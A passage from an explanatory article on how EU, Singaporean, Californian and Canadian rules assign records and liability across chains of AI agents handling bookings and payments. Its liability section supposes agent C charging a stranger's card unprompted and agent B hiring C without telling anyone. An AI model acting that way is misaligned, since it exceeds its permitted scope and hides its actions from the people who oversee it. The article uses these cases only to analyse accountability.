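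The register covers more than one hop, but only toward suppliers. It would include D's owner and E, but not the owners of A and B, who are C's customers. It also records contracts rather than individual charges, so it couldn't show whether D screened this traveller's payment. EU supervisors use the registers to decide which technology suppliers are critical to the financial sector, which could also help them notice shared weaknesses, such as hundreds of agents depending on the same model.

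A bank that offered A to its customers might not have to record B. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) confirmed that a direct supplier's service falls outside the register if it isn't a technology service, and B's owner could argue that it sells travel rather than technology. DORA also defines technology services as those a supplier provides "on an ongoing basis", which may exclude an agent hired for one booking. How regulators would classify such an agent is untested.

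### Why the Commission removed one article

DORA also tasked the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, with writing a standard on subcontracting. They submitted a draft in July 2024. Dillon Eustace, an Irish law firm, explains in *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* that Article 5 would have required financial firms to monitor the risks from subcontractors behind critical or important functions. The firms would have had to focus on the subcontractors that effectively underpinned the service, and could have relied on their direct supplier's information where appropriate.

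The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025. According to the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), DORA required them to specify the conditions for subcontracting, and rules on monitoring the chain went beyond that. The Authorities accepted the removal of Article 5 in March. The Commission's objection concerned the Authorities' legal powers, so it isn't evidence that monitoring the whole chain would be too expensive or ineffective.

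Much of the draft survived in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025). Applied to C, D and E, it requires the following for critical or important functions:

- Before signing the contract, C's owner must establish that D's owner can identify all the relevant subcontractors and tell C's owner about them.
- D's owner must monitor E's service and take responsibility for it.
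- E must give C's owner and the financial authorities the same rights of access and inspection as D's owner gives them.
- D's owner must announce any material change of subcontractor in advance. C's owner can object, and can end the contract if D's owner goes ahead anyway.

Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, noted that the duty to learn about subcontractors before signing would remain even with the article deleted. The preamble still describes identifying the overall chain as "essential". Day-to-day monitoring now falls mainly on each supplier, but C's owner keeps the final responsibility and can't meet it just by accepting D's assessment of E.

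The inspection right lets C's owner check beyond D if D's reports seem implausibly good. But the right is useful only if E has kept records, and the notice period again favours suppliers that both sides agreed on in advance.

### Logs under the AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Booking a flight isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties normally wouldn't apply to A and B. If C offered payment in instalments and assessed the traveller's creditworthiness, that part of the chain would probably be high-risk.

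Article 12 of the Act requires such a system to be able to record events automatically. The system's provider and the company that uses it must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The logs should help them identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require a shared task number for the whole chain. C's log could contain enough to explain the credit decision without showing what the traveller originally asked A to do.

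Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools or components used in the system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. C's owner would clearly need an agreement with a company that supplies C's income-checking tool, but it is less clear whether the owner would also need one with a company that supplies part of that tool. The Act exempts many free and open-source tools from this duty.

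None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

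Systems already on the market before the relevant date can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so regulators may have to decide whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change. Companies also lack detailed instructions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

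The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office power over systems built on their provider's own model, with some exceptions. The office can order a company to explain its system and to keep the data needed to check compliance with the Act. If A's owner made its own model but B's owner licensed one from an unrelated company, the office would supervise A and a national authority would supervise B. The office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the traveller couldn't use these powers to trace a lost 240 euros.

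### Who answers when an agent acts alone

Official guidance written for agents is newer. Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what each agent can do and access, decide which actions need human approval, and restrict agents to approved services. The last recommendation is consistent with the approved lists that EU privacy and finance rules favour. The framework is voluntary, and people and organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

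Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If agent C charges a stranger's card, C's owner can't escape liability by arguing that nobody told C to do it. The stranger still has to prove the rest of the case, and the owner can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

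The statute doesn't require any records, but if A's owner wants to blame B, it needs evidence of what it asked B to do. The text doesn't settle whether A's owner "used" C when B hired C without telling anyone, so a court would have to decide how far up the chain the rule reaches.

In an earlier Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Only one company was involved, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the blame among the owners of several agents.

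The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal files, but not a purely financial loss such as a double charge. Where it applies, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. An agent's owner who kept no useful logs could therefore find it much harder to defend a claim, even if another agent in the chain made the mistake.
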